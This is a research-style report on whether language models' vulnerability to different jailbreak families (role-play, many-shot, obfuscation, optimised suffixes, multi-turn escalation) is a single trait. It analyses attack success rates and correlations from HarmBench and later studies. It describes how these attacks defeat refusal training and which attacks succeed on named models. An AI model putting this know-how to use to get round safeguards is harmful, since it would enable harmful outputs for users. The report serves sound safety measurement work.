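# Is jailbreak susceptibility one trait? How vulnerability to different attack families is related in language models

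## Jailbreaks, attack families and what a single trait would predict

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a safety-trained language model to comply with a harmful request it would refuse if asked plainly. Users began sharing jailbreaks for ChatGPT on social media soon after its release. Researchers have since published dozens of methods and grouped them into families, such as role-play and obfuscation, by how they work. Test results are often reported as one number per model, which suggests that resistance to jailbreaks is a single property that models have to different degrees. That may be right, but a model might also resist role-play for one reason and ciphers for another, in which case its resistance to one would be a poor predictor of its resistance to the other.

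### Refusal and how testers measure its failure

A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Its developer then trains it to follow instructions and refuse requests for harmful help, typically by rewarding responses that human raters, or a model standing in for them, prefer. This safety training leaves the model's abilities in place. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) describe a jailbreak attack as an attempt to elicit behaviour the model has learned to avoid, using a modified version of a prompt for that behaviour. Commercial products may also filter the model's inputs and outputs, according to *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, Help Net Security's account of the International AI Safety Report. An attack on a product can therefore fail even when the model alone would have complied.

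The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a response judged harmful. The plain-request rate is the share of harmful requests a model complies with without an attack. In many studies a request counts as broken if any attempt on it works, so ASR depends heavily on the number of attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) critiqued a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31% on the same model. The first attack's score came from drawing 392 responses to each request and keeping the one that a scoring model rated most harmful, while the second's came from a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success per draw has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 draws.

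Simply repeating a request can account for much of an attack's success. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 attacks. In the 2024 version of the study, Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, gave harmful responses to 31% of plain requests. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests 50 times each, with the randomness of the output turned up, 83% of them received at least one response judged harmful. They used a different judge, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Some of the requests were not very harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

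A person, a trained classifier or, increasingly, another language model decides which responses count as harmful. Standards vary. Wei and colleagues, for example, recorded whether the model refused, answered on topic or did something unclear, but did not score the quality of the answer.

If a judge's error rates differ between models, equally vulnerable models can appear to differ. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each give harmful responses to 50% of requests. The judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured ASR is 46% for one and 60% for the other. This happens if, for the first system, the judge catches 76% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, while for the second it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%.

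Real judges can do much worse than that. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared several judges with human majority votes on 596 responses. Three language-model judges caught between 6% and 65% of the responses that people had called harmful, while a purpose-built classifier caught 97% but also flagged too many harmless ones. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), automated judges did little better than chance at matching human labels. That sample was hard, though, because it included only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which removed the easy refusals, and the researchers had balanced the truly harmful responses against the false alarms.

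### Five families of attack

Role-play attacks give the model a character to play or set the request inside a fiction, so that a harmful answer seems to fit the role or story. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) puts requests presented as research, games or jokes in the same family, and notes that people often combine these framings.

Many-shot jailbreaking relies on in-context learning, a large model's tendency to continue a pattern set by examples in its prompt. The attacker fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests and puts the real request at the end. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil and colleagues (2024) used hundreds of examples and found that the attack's effectiveness followed a power law in the number of examples. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, with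 the power law describing how improbable the harmful reply is under the model.

Obfuscation disguises a request but leaves its content recoverable, for example by encoding it, splitting up its words or translating it into a language that is rare in the training data. It works when the model can read the disguised request but its safety training didn't cover that kind of text. A model too weak to decode the request resists the attack regardless of its safety training.

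An optimised suffix is a string of characters that a search algorithm adds to the end of a request. The algorithm alters the string piece by piece, keeping changes that make the model more likely to agree, and the result often looks like gibberish. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses a model's gradients to choose the changes, so the attacker needs access to that model's weights. Attackers can then try the finished string on a closed model.

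Multi-turn escalation spreads the request over several messages that each look harmless alone, and the aim emerges gradually. A filter that reads one message at a time therefore sees little evidence of the aim. Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 students attack an Italian model this way and collected 1,364 conversations, with about three adversarial prompts each.

These five families are a convenient grouping, and other researchers divide attacks differently. Chu and colleagues group them by how attackers produce the prompt, which puts GCG in the same category as PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request based on the target's replies. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, separate the two, and classify any attack that fits several categories by its "dominant mechanism". *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) bases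 its categories on which domains of language the model's training covered.

The clearest account of why the headings overlap comes from Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, who rebuilt 30 published attacks and gave each two labels. The search label records how the attacker arrives at the prompt:

- by writing it in a single pass
- by sampling many random variants
- by adapting from the attack's own history without looking at the target's replies
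- by revising in response to those replies

The carrier label describes how the prompt packages the request, which can be in a reworded sentence, a scenario or role, a formal structure such as code or an equation, a disguise that the model must undo, or a mixture of these. Role-play and obfuscation are ways of packaging a request, whereas suffix optimisation is a way of searching for a prompt. Multi-turn escalation has no label of its own on either axis. Of the five multi-turn attacks in the collection, four package the request in a scenario or role and one in a formal structure.

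An attack that plays out a scenario over several messages is classed as role-play under one scheme and as multi-turn under another. If a study counts near-identical attacks under both headings, vulnerability to the two families will correlate because the attacks overlap, whether or not a single trait makes models vulnerable to both.

### What the hypothesis predicts

The single-trait hypothesis is that one underlying property of a model explains most of its susceptibility to every attack family. In its simplest form, a model's score under a family has three parts: a level set by how strong that family's attacks are, a contribution from the trait, and a remainder specific to that model and family. The level can differ between families by any amount, so obfuscation need not work as often as role-play for the hypothesis to hold.

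What it does require is a pattern in the model-level correlations, that is, the correlations over a set of models between their success rates under two families. All of them should be positive, and their sizes should hang together. If the remainders are unrelated to each other, the correlation between two families equals the product of their separate correlations with the trait:

r(role-play, obfuscation) = r(role-play, trait) × r(obfuscation, trait)

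If the two values on the right are 0.9 and 0.8, the families should correlate at 0.72. Statisticians infer unobserved variables, called factors, from such correlations. If susceptibility is one trait, they should find one factor far larger than any other. Apart from noise, models should rank in much the same order on every attack family. The factor should also explain nearly all of the correlation between families, so a model that does worse on role-play than its trait level suggests should be no more likely than any other to do worse than expected on obfuscation.

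The rival view is that models have several weaknesses that vary separately. The correlations between attack families would then form clusters. For example, susceptibility to role-play might correlate with susceptibility to multi-turn escalation, while susceptibility to many-shot attacks correlates with neither. Some correlations could be near zero or even negative. A more capable model might recognize a role-play attack that fools a weaker one, but be vulnerable to requests in a cipher that the weaker one cannot read. The ranking of models under role-play would then be roughly the reverse of their ranking under obfuscation.

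Positive correlations between attack families are, alone, weaker evidence for a single trait than they seem, because they can arise without one. A developer with a large safety budget can train a model against each family separately, and the model will then resist all of them for unrelated reasons. A model that often complies with harmful requests without any attack will also often count as broken under every family. Negative correlations are much harder to reconcile with a single trait, provided the measurements are sound.

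### Correlations across models and across prompts

Many studies report a different quantity, the prompt-level correlation, which compares how often two models break on each prompt in a set. It shows whether the two models tend to break on the same prompts, but not whether a model that resists one attack family also resists another. The invented figures below give the percentage of attempts on which each model breaks. Models A, B and C form one study, and D, E and F another.

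| Model | Role-play, prompt 1 | Role-play, prompt 2 | Obfuscation, prompt 1 | Obfuscation, prompt 2 | Role-play average | Obfuscation average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 70 | 50 | 70 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 90 | 30 | 70 | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| E | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| F | 70 | 10 | 90 | 30 | 40 | 60 |

Among A, B and C, the model-level correlation between role-play and obfuscation is +1, as a single trait would predict. Yet A and B break on opposite prompts (a prompt-level correlation of −1), and C's pattern is unrelated to either. Among D, E and F, largely the same prompts break each model, with prompt-level correlations of 0.8 or more for every pair. But their model-level correlation between role-play and obfuscation is −1, so the model most vulnerable to role-play is the least vulnerable to obfuscation.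 Therefore, finding that prompts which break one model tend to break others does not, by itself, support the claim that susceptibility is one trait.

Prompt-level figures also need many responses per prompt. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared the highest and lowest harm scores among ten responses to each jailbreak prompt. The two scores were the same for most prompts, but for nearly one in five they were at opposite ends of the scale. Each repeat of a study that samples one response per prompt will therefore give a rather different vulnerability profile (the pattern of a model's rates over many prompts or attacks).

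### An average without a trait

An average over attack families can be useful even if the model-level correlations turn out to be weak. A decathlon total ranks athletes usefully although throwing and distance running draw on different abilities. The total is an index defined by the scoring table, and it does not measure a single underlying ability. Similarly, a company that expects attacks in roughly the proportions of a test suite can use the average ASR to forecast how often attacks on its model will succeed.

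The mean then depends heavily on the proportion of each kind of attack. In the Fang and colleagues collection, 11 of the 30 attacks place the request in a scenario or role and another 11 disguise it, so an unweighted mean mostly reflects those two kinds of attack. The collection has no many-shot attacks or gradient-optimised suffixes, so its mean cannot reflect them.

An average success rate can also understate the risk from a determined attacker, who keeps going until something works. For that case, *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes union coverage, the share of requests that at least one variant of an attack breaks. If two variants each break 40% of requests, their mean success rate is 40%, but their union coverage can range from 40%, if they break the same requests, to 80%, if they break entirely different ones. The measure concerns variants within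 one family, but the same reasoning applies to an attacker who switches between families.

Unlike an index, a single trait would allow prediction beyond the attacks tested. If susceptibility is one property, a low average over four attack families is a reason to expect a low rate on a fifth that nobody has tried. If it is several, the average describes only the four families tested. The spread of one model's scores cannot show which is true, because attacks differ in strength. In tests by Fang and colleagues, GPT-5.1 averaged 29.5%, with individual attacks ranging from 0% to 94%. That range is compatible with a single trait as long as the attacks that succeed against GPT-5.1 do at least as well against models that are more vulnerable overall.

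## Theoretical reasons to expect one weakness or several

Whether resistance to one attack family should predict resistance to another depends on why the attacks work. In the most widely used explanation, Wei and colleagues trace jailbreaks to two separate failures of safety training, which suggests at least two traits. Later work on how models refuse suggests a single trait. If every refusal comes from the same internal decision, every jailbreak has to overturn that decision, and a model whose decision is easy to overturn should be vulnerable to all jailbreaks.

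### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues call the first failure competing objectives. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would conflict with the model's training to follow instructions and continue text plausibly. For example, the prompt can set rules about the form of the answer that leave little room for a refusal. The rules are harmless in themselves, so instruction training favours obeying them. Once the model has started an answer in that form, a refusal would be an improbable continuation, so pretraining favours carrying on.

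They argue that the conflict comes from the training method, and that more data or a larger model won't remove it. Their example is the objective that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4. In outline, the training maximises:

reward from raters − penalty for drifting from the original model + credit for predicting pretraining text

Only the first term rewards refusals. The other two pull the model back towards its behaviour before safety training, so some trade-off remains even if the developer carries out the training perfectly.

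The second failure, mismatched generalisation, is a gap between pretraining and safety training, which covers far fewer kinds of text. Obfuscation exploits this kind of gap. The main example is Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 complied with 3% of 32 harmful requests in plain English and with 34% in a Base64 version.

Wei and colleagues tested the first idea by changing the part of an attack meant to create the conflict. One attack required the answer to start with an agreeable phrase and worked on 22% of requests to GPT-4, compared with 6% when the required opening was a neutral greeting. Another restricted the model's wording to rule out the usual refusals, and its success rate fell from 25% to zero when the researchers reversed the restrictions. So the conflict seems to matter, not just the oddness of the prompt. The coverage gap is harder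 to check because the researchers could not see what was in the safety training of GPT-4 or Claude. They describe their evidence as "indirect confirmation".

### Sorting the five families

Role-play and obfuscation are the clear cases. The other three families fit both explanations to some extent.

| Attack family | Competing objectives | Mismatched generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Main cause: refusing means dropping the role | Minor, unless the scenario is very unusual |
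| Many-shot | Main cause: refusing breaks the pattern in the prompt | Possible, if safety training has few very long prompts |
| Obfuscation | Minor | Main cause: safety training did not cover the disguise |
| Optimised suffix | Plausible: the search favours strings that lead to agreement | Plausible: the strings look unlike ordinary requests |
| Multi-turn escalation | Plausible: refusing breaks with the conversation so far | Plausible: safety training has few long conversations |

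Researchers disagree about several of these rows. Xu and colleagues attribute the success of multi-turn attacks largely to safety data that consist mostly of short, single exchanges, which is a case of mismatched generalisation. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) defines competing-objectives attacks as searches for a prompt that makes harmful output as likely as possible, which would include optimised suffixes.

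*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* instead attributes the success of optimised suffixes to a third failure, lack of robustness, in which small changes that a person would ignore alter the model's output. It places this failure among harmful requests for which safety training has too few examples, and mismatched generalisation in text that safety training does not cover at all. Because coverage is a matter of degree, it would be hard to show that an attack exploits one failure and not the other.

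*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (June 2026) still uses the two-failure scheme to sort attacks before proposing a detector. Even if the scheme is useful for sorting attacks, it is a weak theory if researchers can move a family from one type of failure to the other after seeing the results, because almost any set of correlations will then fit it.

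If the table is right, role-play and obfuscation share the least and should have the weakest correlation. Role-play and many-shot attacks should correlate strongly, while suffixes and multi-turn escalation should correlate moderately with every other family. These predictions assume that the two failures vary separately from model to model. The theory does not establish this, since a developer with a large safety budget may reduce both.

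Mismatched generalisation may also not be a single weakness. A model can have many gaps in its safety training, and closing one doesn't necessarily close the others. For instance, training a model to refuse requests in rare languages may not help it refuse requests written in cipher. Wei and colleagues found that these gaps can be uneven. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 were about equally vulnerable to Base64 (34% and 38%) and to prompts that buried the request among unrelated ones (44% and 47%). But when the attack asked for text in the style of a familiar website, which the researchers also class as mismatched generalisation, GPT-4 complied with 38% of requests and Claude with none.

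Vulnerability to competing-objectives attacks could more plausibly depend on a single quantity, the weight that training gave to safety relative to other objectives. But a developer can patch one form of these attacks while others still work. Of four role-play prompts popular at the time, three never worked on Claude v1.3 and the fourth worked on 9% of requests. Claude also refused a harmless request in the same role-play format, which suggests that it had learned to reject the format. Two other competing-objectives attacks, which restricted the model's wording or style, still worked on 16% and 25% of requests.

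Across the three models in the study, the most effective role-play prompt and the Base64 attack gave opposite rankings:

| Model | Role-play prompt | Base64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 3% |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 34% |
| Claude v1.3 | 0% | 38% |

This is weaker evidence against a single trait than it looks, because it covers only three models, and GPT-4 and Claude differ on Base64 by a single request. GPT-3.5 scored low on Base64 because it could not understand the input, the researchers concluded. In 91% of cases it neither refused nor gave an on-topic answer. The reversal therefore rests on one model that could not read the attack and another that had probably been trained specifically against role-play. Incomprehension and targeted training are both reasons to expect low correlations between these families, but neither shows that refusal itself consists of several separate mechanisms.

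### One decision behind every refusal

Different jailbreaks could exploit a common weakness if refusal depends on one internal signal, which harmful requests normally raise. A jailbreak would then succeed only if it kept that signal low, whether by fiction, a cipher or a string of gibberish. Models in which the signal is easy to suppress should therefore be vulnerable to every family of attack.

The strongest support for a single shared weakness comes from *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024). The study tested GCG suffixes, PAIR, a genetic algorithm that evolves prompts, and a set of human-written jailbreaks on three models. All four kinds of attack shifted the models' internal activity in a similar direction, away from the pattern typical of harmful requests and towards that of harmless ones. When the researchers restored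 the refusal signal to its usual level for harmful requests, all four attacks succeeded far less often. They conclude that the attacks share a universal mechanism.

The word "universal" is too strong for a result based on these four attacks. They include no many-shot prompts, multi-turn conversations or ciphers, and ciphers are the family that the two-failure account most clearly separates from role-play. The measurements of internal activity covered only attacks that had succeeded, so they show the internal state that successful attacks produce but little about how hard it is for each kind of attack to produce it. A model may have one refusal signal that role-play suppresses easily and ciphers hardly at all, while the reverse may be true in another model.

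Refusing a harmful request may also involve more than one step that a jailbreak can defeat. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that recognising a request as harmful and deciding to refuse it correspond to distinct patterns of activity in the model. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) reports that the harmfulness and refusal signals diverge in certain layers of models from five families.

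That would allow two kinds of weakness even if all refusals pass through the same final decision. One model might fail to detect disguised harm, while another might detect it and comply anyway. The first weakness may correspond to mismatched generalisation and the second to competing objectives. The first link is a guess, because Zhao and colleagues tested suffixes, persuasion and prompt templates, but no ciphers.

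The single-trait hypothesis requires a common weakness that is stronger in some models than in others. Xu and colleagues argue that language models are inherently vulnerable because they all tend to cooperate and to continue text in the direction it has started. If that tendency were equally strong in every model, it would raise every success rate, but it would not explain differences between models or create correlations across them.

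Both theories can explain why attacks that combine several techniques succeed. Wei and colleagues joined two competing-objectives attacks to Base64 and succeeded on 56% of requests to GPT-4 and 66% to Claude, while the best of the three alone succeeded on 34% and 38%. The combination may have exploited two weaknesses at once, or each part may have weakened the same refusal signal, enough in total to stop the model from refusing.

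A more recent claim has the same problem. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) report that a single technique succeeded against OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b in one of seven harm categories (14.3%), and a combination of techniques in five (71.4%). They take this as support for mismatched generalisation, but one of the techniques is an educational framing, which they list as an example of competing objectives.

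### Two causes and a correlation of zero

The two arguments are compatible. Refusal strength could affect every attack family while something else, such as capability, helps some attacks and hinders others. A small invented model shows what that would do to the correlations. Let S be a model's refusal strength and C its capability, both with mean 0 and variance 1 and unrelated to each other. The susceptibilities to three attack families, A, B and D, are:

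A = −0.8S + noise

B = −0.6S + 0.6C + noise

D = −0.6S − 0.6C + noise

The noise terms are independent of everything else and scaled so that each total variance is 1. A higher score means a more vulnerable model, so stronger refusal lowers all three scores. Family A could be an attack that any model can understand. Family B could be a cipher, which a model has to decode before it can comply. Family D could be a deception that more capable models recognize.

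How much capability matters to B depends partly on the judge. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) fine-tuned models on jailbreaks and found that many of their responses to ciphers and rare languages scored much lower for harmfulness than the models' refusal rates would suggest. This is probably because these disguises make the answers worse. Capability would therefore matter more under a judge that grades the content of answers than under one that only counts refusals.

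Because every variance is 1, the correlation between two families is the sum of the products of their coefficients:

r(A, B) = (−0.8)(−0.6) = 0.48

r(A, D) = (−0.8)(−0.6) = 0.48

r(B, D) = (−0.6)(−0.6) + (0.6)(−0.6) = 0.36 − 0.36 = 0

Scores on B and D depend equally on refusal strength, yet they are uncorrelated, because capability affects them in opposite directions and cancels the correlation that refusal strength creates. No single trait can produce these three correlations. If one trait were the only shared cause, B and D could be uncorrelated only if one of them were unrelated to the trait. That one could not then correlate with A, but both do.

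So a zero correlation between two families is good evidence against a single trait that explains everything, but weak evidence that the families have nothing in common. In this example, the average of B and D is a better guide to refusal strength than A is. Capability cancels out of the average, which correlates with S at −0.85, compared with −0.80 for A.

In practice, the developers of the most capable models may also do the most safety training. If S and C correlate at 0.5, with the coefficients and noise unchanged, B and D remain uncorrelated, but A's correlation with B drops to 0.30 and its correlation with D rises to 0.62. These figures might lead someone to conclude that A and D exploit the same weakness and B exploits a different one, although refusal strength has the same direct effect on B as on D.

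The choice of models matters even more. Among models of equal capability, only refusal strength and noise vary, and B and D correlate at 0.56. Among models with equal refusal strength but different capability, they correlate at −0.56. A study of similarly sized models and a study of models from tiny to frontier scale could therefore disagree about whether vulnerability to the two families is positively correlated, even if both measured the attacks perfectly.

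## Studies that test many models against many attacks

Calculating a model-level correlation requires success rates for at least two attacks on the same models, with the same requests and the same judge. Several research teams have produced such data, mostly to compare attacks or rank models.

### HarmBench

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 attacks on 33 models, including Llama 2, GPT-4 and Claude 2. The models are several generations old, but the study is useful because it reports each attack's success rate on each model. Its text results cover 29 models, 15 attacks and a baseline of plain requests. Half of the 400 text requests are self-contained, and the rest ask for copyrighted material or refer to an accompanying passage.

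The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 13B to judge responses for everything except copyright. This judge counts a response as harmful if the model clearly tried to fulfill the request, even if the result was wrong, such as code with errors. A weak model is therefore less likely to look safe just because its answers are poor. The researchers also fixed the length of the responses, because length alone could change the measured ASR by up to 30% under the simpler judges of earlier studies. For attacks that produce several prompts per request, they reported the share of prompts that succeed, so extra attempts do not raise the score.

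The researchers conclude that no attack works on every model and that every model is weak against at least one attack. The second claim holds for the open models. Llama 2 was the most robust family apart from a model the researchers had trained against GCG, yet it still gave harmful responses to 28% to 36% of the self-contained requests when GCG used the model's own weights to search for suffixes. But no attack succeeded more than 5% of the time against Claude 2 or Claude 2.1. For those two models, the researchers could not run attacks that require access to the weights, and Anthropic's interface included filters they could not switch off.

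Attacks succeeded at similar rates on models from the same family, across sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters, but at very different rates on different families. For instance, GCG succeeded on 87% to 90% of requests to Vicuna, which is built on Llama 2's pretrained weights. Mazeika and colleagues attribute such gaps to training data and methods.

### Correlations between four attacks

The Spearman correlations in the next table were calculated for this report from HarmBench's results on the 200 self-contained requests. A Spearman correlation compares rankings, so it does not matter that one attack is stronger than another. The calculation covers 28 models and leaves out the one trained against GCG. It uses four attacks that the researchers ran on all 28:

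- transferred GCG, which reuses suffixes that the search found on open models
- TAP, a relative of PAIR, in which a second model explores many rewritings of the request and keeps the promising ones
- PAP, in which a second model rewrites the request using techniques of persuasion
- human jailbreaks, a fixed set of role-play prompts that users had shared online

Only two of these, the suffixes and the role-play prompts, clearly belong to one of the five families described earlier. HarmBench does not include ciphers, multi-turn conversations or many-shot prompts, so it cannot be used to test the pairs of families that should, in theory, have the weakest correlations.

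| Pair of attacks | Success rates | After subtracting plain-request rates | With plain-request rates held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred GCG and TAP | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Transferred GCG and human jailbreaks | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Transferred GCG and PAP | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| TAP and human jailbreaks | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| TAP and PAP | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| PAP and human jailbreaks | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.55 |

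The first column looks like strong support for a single trait, because all six correlations are at least 0.85, including those between role-play prompts and suffixes, which work in very different ways. The highest correlation may be partly due to overlap between the attacks, since Fang and colleagues class TAP's prompts as scenarios or roles, like most human jailbreaks.

Another explanation is that some of these models had hardly any safety training. Zephyr 7B, whose developers trained it to be helpful but not to avoid harmful output, complied with 83% of plain requests (harmful requests made without an attack), while Llama 2 7B complied with none. Zephyr will look more vulnerable than Llama 2 under almost any attack, whatever the attack exploits. Across the 28 models, compliance with plain requests correlates with the success rates of the four attacks at between 0.83 and 0.90. It therefore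 predicts the models' ranking under one attack almost as well as results from another attack do.

### Allowing for plain requests

Subtracting each model's plain-request rate from its success rates is one way to remove general willingness to comply. The correlations in the second column remain positive, but three fall below 0.5.

However, subtraction is seriously flawed because a model that already complies with most plain requests has little room to get worse. Zephyr complied with 83% of plain requests, so no attack could add more than 17 points, and under transferred GCG suffixes its rate fell 4 points, to 79%. Ranking the 28 models by points gained therefore wrongly makes Zephyr the least vulnerable to those suffixes, ahead of Claude 2.1, which gave harmful responses to 1% of requests.

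The three lowest correlations in the column all involve PAP, which was less successful than a plain request on 16 of the 28 models. Its success rates go no higher than 31%, while plain-request rates go up to 83%, so the difference between the two is mostly the plain-request rate with its sign reversed. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence about persuasion. Subtraction can also raise correlations, because a plain-request rate that is too low by chance makes a model's gains under every attack look too large.

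The last column gives partial correlations, which partly avoid the problem of limited room. They remove the part of each attack's ranking that the plain-request ranking predicts, then correlate what is left. The results lie between 0.43 and 0.66, so models that do worse on one attack than their plain-request rates would suggest also tend to do worse than expected on the others, but this tendency is much weaker than the first column implies.

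A third check is to keep only the models that mostly refuse plain requests, here the 15 of 28 that complied with fewer than 15% of them. Among these 15, the six correlations between attacks range from 0.81 to 0.93, about as high as in the full set. But six of the 15 are Llama 2 or Claude models, and these six have low rates under all four attacks. Among the other nine, from five developers, the correlations range from 0.48 to 0.87.

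So willingness to comply with plain requests explains a good deal of the agreement but probably not all of it. Nine models are too few to estimate how much is left unexplained, and models from the same developer are hardly independent. A cleaner test would use only the requests that a model refuses when asked plainly and count how many of them each attack gets it to comply with. That requires results for individual requests, because averages do not show whether an attack succeeds on requests the model had refused or only on those it already complied with.

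### A different version of the same attack

Results also depend on which attack represents a family. Ordinary GCG runs its search on the target model, and Mazeika and colleagues report its results for 18 open models, not counting the one trained against it. The next table, also calculated for this report, compares ordinary GCG with the transferred version on those 18 models. The second column of figures leaves out the three Llama 2 models.

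| Pair of attacks | 18 open models | Without Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCG and human jailbreaks | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Ordinary GCG and TAP | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary GCG and transferred GCG | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Transferred GCG and human jailbreaks | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Transferred GCG and TAP | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| TAP and human jailbreaks | 0.86 | 0.76 |

The two versions of GCG (third row) agree with each other no better than ordinary GCG agrees with human-written role-play, even though both versions use the same kind of suffix. This makes it doubtful that optimised suffixes exploit a separate weakness, as the first two rows alone might suggest.

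Results for Orca 2 7B, a Microsoft model, suggest one reason. Ordinary GCG, which fitted suffixes to Orca's own weights, succeeded on 56% of requests, the lowest rate outside the Llama 2 family, while suffixes transferred from other models succeeded on 82%. Orca was evidently vulnerable to suffixes, but the search had failed to find good ones. A low success rate can mean that a model resists an attack or that the attack's search worked badly on it, and only the first is evidence about the model's safety training.

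The correlations also depend heavily on the three Llama 2 models, which have the lowest scores under every attack in the table. Without them, all the correlations drop, and the one between ordinary GCG and TAP nearly disappears.

### Model effects, attack effects and interactions

Success rates can vary because some models are more vulnerable than others, because some attacks are stronger than others, or because particular attacks suit particular models. A simple way to separate these is to write each success rate as a sum:

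success rate = overall mean + model effect + attack effect + interaction

The model effect is a model's average over all attacks minus the overall mean. The attack effect is an attack's average over all models minus the overall mean. The remainder is the interaction, which also includes measurement error when there is only one figure for each model-attack pair.

The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo is a clear example of an interaction between model and attack. The mean success rate over the four attacks and 28 models in the first table is 37.7%. This model's average is 8.3 points below that mean, and the average for human jailbreaks is 4.8 points below it. Without an interaction, human jailbreaks would have succeeded on about 25% of requests to this model. They succeeded on 2.7%, so the interaction is about −22 points.

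The June version of the same model is a useful comparison:

| Version of GPT-3.5 Turbo | Plain requests | Human jailbreaks | Transferred GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 16.5% | 25.9% | 45.6% |
| November 2023 | 35.0% | 2.7% | 55.8% |

Between the two versions, the model became more willing to comply with plain requests and more vulnerable to suffix attacks, but almost immune to popular role-play prompts. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI trained the later version to recognize those prompts, as Anthropic seems to have done with Claude v1.3. A drop in vulnerability to only one kind of attack is hard to reconcile with the strict form of the single-trait hypothesis.

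Across all 112 combinations of model and attack, differences between models account for 58% of the variance, differences between attacks for 29%, and interaction and error together for 13%. Among the fifteen models that mostly refused plain requests, the shares are similar, at 60%, 24% and 16%. (These figures too were calculated for this report.)

Attacks can differ in strength even if susceptibility is one trait, so the attack effect is not evidence for or against the hypothesis. The model effect and the interaction between model and attack are relevant, but a large model effect may only reflect differences in models' general willingness to comply.

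A large interaction is also ambiguous, because it counts against a single trait only if models change places in the ranking from one attack to another. If one attack separates models widely and another only slightly, but both put them in the same order, the sum above will show an interaction even though a single trait could explain the whole pattern. In HarmBench, for example, success ranges from 2% to 88% under TAP and from 0% to 31% under PAP, yet the two rankings correlate at 0.92.

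### Changes in order among newer models

Fang and colleagues tested all 30 of their attacks on ten models, using a standard set of harmful requests called AdvBench and GPT-4o as the judge. The models range from Llama 2 7B to GPT-5.1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. None of the attacks needs the model's weights.

How well each type of attack worked depended strongly on the model. Attacks that try many random variants had an average success rate of 51% on GPT-5.1 and 45% on GPT-4. Attacks that revise the prompt in response to the model's replies averaged 27% on GPT-5.1 and 72% on GPT-4. GPT-5.1 therefore appears slightly more vulnerable than GPT-4 to the first type and far less vulnerable to the second.

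That result is less certain than it seems, because only five attacks in the collection use random variants. Two of the five are versions of the same method, which asks the model to handle a harmful and a harmless task together. They scored 94% and 90% on GPT-5.1. The other three must have averaged about 23%, so this one method accounts for most of GPT-5.1's weakness to random variants.

The same two versions also raise GPT-5.1's average for attacks that disguise the request. It gave harmful responses to 26% of requests across all eleven attacks in this category, but to about 11% when these two are excluded. GPT-5.1 may have a gap in its safety training that this method happens to reach, which would fit the idea that mismatched generalisation consists of many separate gaps. Because results differ so much within the category, testing a single disguise attack could make GPT-5.1 look either nearly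 safe or nearly defenceless.

The models differ more clearly on attacks that put the request in a formal structure such as code, which had an average success rate of 65% on GPT-5.1 and 2% on gpt-oss-120b. Fang and colleagues suggest that commercial assistants need to handle code and structured queries reliably, which leaves more room for attacks in those formats. They did not test this explanation, and the category has only three attacks.

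At the other extreme, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful responses to at least 50% of requests under every one of the 30 attacks. The interactions Fang and colleagues describe occur mostly among models that resist many attacks. This may be because those models have been patched unevenly, or because a model that almost every attack breaks leaves little room for differences between attacks.

### A strong attack on a robust model

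In the study by Fang and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b had the lowest average attack success rate, at 9%. Half of the attacks never worked on it. But an attack that makes the model undo a series of disguises succeeded on 82% of requests, and one that presents the request as part of a crime report succeeded on 51%.

*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) reports an even sharper contrast for the same model, gpt-oss-120b. The study compared five ways of making 50 HarmBench requests to four open models, and a judge scored each response for harm from 0 to 5. When asked plainly, gpt-oss-120b never gave a response that scored 4 or more. The researchers' own attack, which searches for a simulated conversation to place before the request, produced such a response for 90% of requests and one with the maximum score for 72%.

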